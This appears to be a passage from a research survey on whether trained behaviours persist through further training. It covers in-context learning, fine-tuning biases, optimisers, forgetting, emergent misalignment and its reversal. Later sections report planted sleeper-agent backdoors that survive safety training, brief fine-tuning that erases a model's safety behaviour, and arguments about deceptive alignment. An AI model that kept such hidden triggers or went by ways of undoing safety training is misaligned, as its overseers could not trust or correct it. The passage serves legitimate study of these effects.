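A network that stops answering from the context may have lost the ability, or may still have it but rely more on memory. The flipped labels in the 2025 experiment show which strategy dominates, while the new labels of 0 and 1 show whether in-context learning still works when memory offers no usable answer. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the two-layer network could use both strategies but gradually shifted towards memory, and it stopped using in-context learning before it lost the ability.

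Even then, the loss was only partial. The second layer kept its function, and a network that started with this layer could learn the in-context strategy quickly. In some two-layer transformers that also had ordinary network layers, in-context learning disappeared and later returned without any intervention. A test at a single point in training therefore can't show that a procedure is permanently lost.

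In language models, too, memorised facts can override context without removing the model's ability to use it. Chan and colleagues trained Gemini Nano 1, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, to memorise where eight people live. Before this training, the model always answered with the city given in the prompt. Afterwards, it sometimes answered with the memorised city when the prompt gave a different one.

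The argument that a deceptive system's goal would survive training assumes that changing the goal would not affect the loss. In-context learning faded in these experiments because an alternative had a lower loss, even if only slightly. The experiments show that base training can replace a procedure that already works, but they don't test what happens when changing the procedure would not lower the loss.

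### Why language models still learn in context

In-context learning fades readily in small transformers but survives in deployed language models, most likely because memory can't replace it for much of the text they process. A document may define a term or introduce a character that appears nowhere else, so the model has to use the context. It also has to do so when tasks never repeat. In their classification experiments, Dragutinović and colleagues assigned labels in a new way for each of about 410 million contexts, far too many for a network to memorise. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that the pattern Gibson and colleagues found with Markov chains also holds in other settings: with enough different training tasks, transformers often kept in-context learning throughout training.

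Language also has many different items with very uneven frequencies, and both features slowed the decline of in-context learning in the 2023 experiments. Developers commonly use weight decay, which may help for the same reason as L2 regularisation. Text often provides exact matches, since a name is usually spelled the same way each time, and exact matches made in-context learning last in the 2025 experiments.

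These explanations are plausible, but they are based mostly on small networks. The largest models in these studies had 1.4 and 1.8 billion parameters, so the studies provide little direct evidence about much larger models. The explanations also don't rule out gradual losses that ordinary use would not reveal, such as Pythia's failure on unseen tokens. Singh and colleagues warned in 2023 that the risk may grow as developers train small models for longer to make them cheaper to run. They recommended testing in-context learning throughout training, because the training loss can keep improving while the ability disappears.

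## Do biases survive when a trained model is trained further?

Developers usually pretrain a model on a large general dataset, then fine-tune it on a smaller one for a particular purpose. The smaller dataset rarely determines everything about the final model, so the result can also depend on the pretrained weights.

### What pretraining leaves behind

Two networks can compute the same function after pretraining and still have different biases in fine-tuning. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues study this in diagonal linear networks in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026). In these networks, each coefficient of a linear model is the product of two weights, one per layer, so a coefficient of 4 could be 2 × 2 or 8 × 0.5. Fine-tuning in their model keeps the first-layer weights and resets the second-layer ones to a common value, so one network starts with a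 first-layer weight of 2 for this feature and the other with 8. (A matching pair of weights with the opposite sign makes the coefficient start at zero.) If the reset value is small, the coefficient at first changes 16 times as fast in the network with the 8, which makes the old feature much easier to reuse.

With very small steps, fine-tuning ends at the exact fit with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for a coefficient β is about β²/(2s) while β is small compared with s, and grows almost in proportion to the size of β once it is much larger. Features with a large s are therefore cheap to use. For each feature,

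s = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b/c)²)) + γ²

b is the coefficient learned in pretraining, c is the overall size of the weights before pretraining, and γ is the reset value of the second layer. The relative scale λ runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the first layer started larger than the second.

Suppose that pretraining learned the coefficients 4 and 1, and the fine-tuning data require β₁ + 2β₂ = 5. The limiting cases of the theory give three different answers:

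| Setting | What the penalty approaches | Where fine-tuning ends |
|---|---|---|
| Large c or γ | The sum of squares, β₁² + β₂² | (1, 2) |
| Small c and γ, λ near 1 | Squares divided by the old coefficients, β₁²/4 + β₂² | Roughly (2.5, 1.25) |
| λ near −1, γ near 0 | The sum of the coefficients' sizes | (0, 2.5) |

Only the result in the middle row depends on pretraining. If the old coefficients had been 1 and 4 instead, fine-tuning would end near (0.3, 2.4). In the last row, fine-tuning favours solutions that use few features, whether or not pretraining used them. A fourth regime lies between these extremes, with some reuse and some preference for few features, but Anguita and colleagues prove that no setting gives both in full.

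The best value of λ depends on how the tasks overlap. This result comes from calculations that use a non-rigorous method from statistical physics and match simulations. In them, the pretraining task used 10% of the features. Lowering λ hurt when the new task used all of those features, and helped when it used only a tenth of them. λ made less difference when there was too little pretraining data to learn the pretraining task well.

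Anguita and colleagues also pretrained an 18-layer convolutional network on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. Shrinking the early layers before pretraining improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and enlarging all the weights reduced it. The individual scales were not always ordered consistently, and the experiment did not control how much the tasks overlapped, so it supports the general direction of the theory more than its details.

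In the diagonal network, λ does not affect the function learned in pretraining, but it does change the result of fine-tuning. Testing the pretrained model's outputs would therefore not reveal this bias, much as tests before fine-tuning did not reveal the belief bias that Itzhak and colleagues traced to pretraining.

### Fine-tuning with the same optimiser

The pretraining optimiser also has effects that persist into fine-tuning. Qu and colleagues found slightly better perplexity when the fine-tuning optimiser matched the pretraining one. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) measured both learning and forgetting, since a method can cause little forgetting simply because it changes the model very little.

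In one study, researchers pretrained GPT-2-small on web text, once with AdamW and once with Muon, then fine-tuned each version on mathematics, instructions and code. They tried a range of learning rates for every fine-tuning method and saved checkpoints during training, to compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task. For both pretrained models and all three tasks, fine-tuning with the same optimiser used in pretraining gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more.

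LoRA, which many people use because they expect it to forget less, also did worse than full fine-tuning with the matching optimiser. For any LoRA-tuned model, Liu and colleagues could find a fully fine-tuned model that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Earlier work had compared the methods only at the learning rate that was best for learning, so it did not test gentler full fine-tuning.

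AdamW also gave the best trade-off when Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on mathematics. This is only half of the crossed comparison, because there was no suitable Muon-pretrained model of this size. From this result alone, AdamW might be better for fine-tuning whichever optimiser was used for pretraining.

Their explanation concerns the signals inside the network. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weights by ΔW, they approximate the forgetting in that layer as

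½ × the average of ‖ΔW x‖²

where x is the layer's input on pretraining data. In models pretrained with AdamW, these inputs are sparser, meaning that a few entries carry most of the signal. Suppose an AdamW-like step changes each of 100 weights by 0.01. An input with a single active entry of 1 changes the output by 0.01. An input of the same length spread over 100 entries of 0.1 can change it by 0.1, which makes the forgetting term 100 times as large. AdamW's steps thus do less damage in a network that AdamW has made sparse. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for a family of optimisers, but they assume the link between optimiser and sparsity, which they had only observed in small models.

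Fine-tuning a model with the same optimiser used to pretrain it does not remove that optimiser's other biases. The GPT-2 pretrained with Muon started with a lower loss than the one pretrained with AdamW on every fine-tuning task, including 3.20 against 3.51 on mathematics. After each model was fine-tuned with its own optimiser, the Muon model was clearly ahead on instructions, slightly ahead on code and slightly behind on mathematics.

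Liu and colleagues suspect that Muon memorises examples before it has learned the patterns in them. They trained models on a mixture of normal text and text with its tokens shuffled, which a model can only memorise, and tested how often the model produced the right next token:

| Optimiser | Normal text | Shuffled text | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 88.9% | 65.0% | 1.143 |
| AdamW | 90.1% | 55.8% | 1.440 |
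| SGD | 93.4% | 32.9% | 2.310 |

SGD's low score on shuffled text partly reflects slower training, as its loss was twice Muon's. The scores on normal text are harder to explain that way, because Muon had the lowest loss and still did worst. This pattern fits Dragutinović and colleagues' finding that a simplified Muon memorised training pairings that SGD generalised from. It is less clear whether the pattern explains the mathematics result, because the shuffled-text experiment did not involve fine-tuning on mathematics.

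### Equal pretraining loss, different models

If the optimiser has a lasting effect on the model, pretraining loss alone cannot show how useful the model will be. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an optimiser based on this idea. Earlier research concentrated on how flat the loss is around the final weights, while *Nexus* focuses on how close together the best weights for different data sources are.

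In their simplest model, each source has a bowl-shaped loss with curvature a, and the bottoms of the bowls are scattered with variance σ². After training on K sources, the expected loss on a new source of the same kind is

training loss + aσ²/K

With a = 1 and ten sources, a variance of 1 adds 0.1 and a variance of 0.25 adds 0.025. A second model whose bowls are closer together but less deep can have the same training loss as the first, and it will then do better on the new source.

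Nexus takes a short series of small steps, each on one randomly chosen source, and passes the total movement to an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW as if it were a gradient. This favours directions that help several sources at once. Chen and colleagues tested models from 130 million to 3 billion parameters. At 3 billion, Nexus reached nearly the same pretraining loss as the baseline, but its loss on data outside the training distribution was 0.012 lower. The reported gains in accuracy were 15% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 8% on MATH500 and 4% on the programming test HumanEval.

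These results show that Nexus's designed bias reached the finished model without appearing in the pretraining loss, but they do not show how long it would last in fine-tuning. In the bowl model, training on enough new data from one source would move both trained models to the bottom of that source's bowl, wherever they started.

### A pull back towards pretraining

A small amount of further training can also undo much of the alignment training that developers use to make language models helpful and safe. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity and compare it to a spring. Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing its training data. In this theory, training on a small new dataset worsens the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment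 data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

"Language Models Resist Alignment" fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets and saved each model at three points. It then trained earlier versions on text from later ones, and later versions on text from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier text gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. The lower loss may reflect a pull towards pretraining, or text from the earlier versions may simply be easier to predict.

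In another experiment, Ji and colleagues looked for a rebound by training Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews in one task, safe answers in the other), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower after the negative training. Scores dropped steeply at first, then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models (Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining data (versions of TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens).

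Training on negative examples should make a model more negative even if it has no tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour, so the fall alone is weak evidence for elasticity. The levelling off and the effect of more pretraining data fit the theory better. Training on neutral examples would be a cleaner test, because the examples themselves could not cause a drift towards the pretrained model's behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples and proposes that those producing large gradients cause most of the reversion.

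### Forgotten or hidden?

When alignment training seems to wear off, the model may have lost what it learned or may have stopped using it. This is easier to study with facts than with values, because a model cannot guess a stranger's date of birth, so a correct answer must come from what it learned.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

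To find out whether the facts were still there, they fine-tuned saved versions of the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The halves shared no facts, so this training could restore the model's ability to answer but could not supply the tested answers. Accuracy on the held-out half was close to 100% after those 150 steps and still 96% at the end of training on the new people, so nearly all of the apparent forgetting was a loss of access to facts the model still stored.

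The same group ran a version of this test on safety. Training on ten examples that encouraged complete obedience reduced the safety score of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals then raised it to about 99%. Unlike the biography test, this doesn't show that the original training survived, because "refuse harmful requests" is a general rule that ten examples might teach from scratch. The test lacked a control model that never had safety training. If the same ten refusals had much less effect on that model, the original safety training must have left something behind.

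Hidden knowledge can even return without the model seeing the original data again. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a transformer on two sets of biographies, A and B, and then trained it on new people whose answers overlapped only with those in B. Recall of A collapsed, then partly recovered although A never reappeared, and later declined slowly. When the new answers overlapped with both sets, recall of both simply declined.

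Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a small model of memory. All the questions have something in common, so learning that the new answers lie in B's region shifts the internal state for every question in the same direction. Suppose the right answer to an old question from A scores 5, the next-best answer in A's region scores 3, and the best in B's region scores 2. If the shift adds 4 to everything in B's region, a wrong answer there scores 6 and beats the right one. The right answer still outscores the others in A's region, so removing the shift makes it the top answer again.

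The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the internal state to a fixed size. In the small model, recall never recovered without it. Because the size is fixed, a large common shift shrinks the part of the state that identifies each person. Once the model has learned that part for the new people, the shift makes them harder to predict, so training reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the lasting decline.

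Interventions support this account. Subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse in the transformer, and removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained language model. Palit and colleagues also credit Kotha and colleagues (2024) with showing that changing the prompt can be enough to restore a lost ability.

### Why a harmful tendency may spread

Further training can also create a bias that extends far beyond the behaviour in its training data. In 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that a survey of experts before the insecure-code result was published showed it was highly unexpected.

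A broad solution can require a smaller change to the weights than a narrow one. Suppose the strength of a model's tendency to give bad advice is g + nf, where f is how financial the question is, g is a general tendency and n is one specific to finance. Every training example has f = 0.5 and a target strength of 1. Gradient descent from zero ends at g = 0.8 and n = 0.4, so on a question with nothing financial in it, the strength is still 0.8. The purely narrow solution, g = 0 and n = 2, is more than twice as far from the start. Both solutions fit the training data, but adding a few ordinary questions with good answers would rule out the broad one.

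Work on real models suggests the same. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that Soligo and co-authors found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that was better behaved in general at the same or a lower training loss. The apparent differences shrank as they tested more answers, and they found no meaningful alternative. All the runs used the same data and similar training, so a narrow solution may exist that none of them could reach.

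Separate runs also seem to develop similar internal mechanisms. Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by adding minimal adapters to nine layers (*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*). *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three separately fine-tuned models and found that three of the five most influential attention heads were in the same places. Replacing the selected heads' contributions with those from the original model greatly reduced misaligned answers.

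The general tendency does not always appear, though. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models learned the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the task performance. Other studies report broad misalignment in models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the size at which it appears probably depends on the data and on what counts as consistent.

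### Does safety training get rid of it?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and co-authors trained language models to behave harmfully when a particular trigger appeared, and safety training failed to remove the behaviour. This is the best-known evidence that undesired behaviour can outlast safety training, but because the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, the study does not estimate how often ordinary training would produce it.

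Emergent misalignment is closer to an unplanned case, because researchers chose the harmful examples but did not specify the broad tendency that followed. This tendency has usually been easier to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that further training on correct data reduced the activity of the internal features most responsible for the misalignment.

The speed of such reversals can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. About 40 good examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it then stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. The study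 shows that the effect of a difference in style can easily be mistaken for a lasting change in alignment, though it covers one base model and measures misalignment with eight questions, each asked 50 times.

The effects of alignment training may also persist in a model that later training has misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then steered the model's internal state in a direction associated with honesty in the original model. Depending on the method, honesty rose to 79.4% or 74.6%, and misaligned answers fell to 24.2% or 20.8%. The direction therefore still worked after fine-tuning, but steering did not simply restore the original model, since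 honesty ended well above its original level and misaligned answers remained common.

### Removed, suppressed or replaced

When a behaviour disappears, training may have removed the mechanism that produced it, suppressed that mechanism so that it remains but has no effect, or replaced it with another. Replacement can also leave the behaviour looking the same. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, for instance, training accuracy did not show that memory had replaced in-context learning.

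An ordinary test of behaviour cannot separate these cases. The most useful measurement is how quickly the old behaviour returns, compared with a control model that never had it:

| What happened | Brief retraining, tested on held-out items | Intervention inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | No faster than in the control | Undoing a simple shift does not help |
| Suppression | Much faster than in the control | Undoing the shift restores the behaviour |
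| Replacement | Fast only if parts of the old mechanism remain | Swapping parts between saved versions shows which mechanism is in use |

Suppose training on ten refusals raises the refusal rate to 99% in a model whose safety training seems to have worn off. Something from the original training probably survived if the same examples raise the control's rate to only 20%, but the test provides little evidence of this if the control reaches 97%. The control should have the same architecture and similar abilities, because a more capable model may learn any rule faster. The retraining examples should also match the originals in length and style, or the comparison could repeat the problem Rao and colleagues found.

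Suppression and removal can both occur in the same model. In the biography experiment of Palit and colleagues, the common shift hid facts that were still stored, while slower changes gradually destroyed them. A recovery test would have suggested suppression early in training and more removal much later.

### Persistence without an inner optimiser

None of these measurements shows why a behaviour lasted. Undesired behaviour might well survive safety training if the network had an inner optimiser that was protecting its goal, as in the argument about deceptive alignment. But a bias can also persist without an inner optimiser. The diagonal linear network contains only products of weights, and it still carries a bias from pretraining into fine-tuning. The biographies survived as stored facts, and Muon's trace survived as a pattern in the weights and internal signals. A planted response to a trigger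 could likewise be a fixed association that safety training left unchanged because the trigger never appeared during that training.

As with the small transformers, attributing a bias's survival to an inner optimiser would require evidence of a search and an objective inside the network. To test the claim that a system protects its goal, researchers could also vary what the system can learn about its training. A fixed habit should survive equally well whether or not the system has information about how training will change it.
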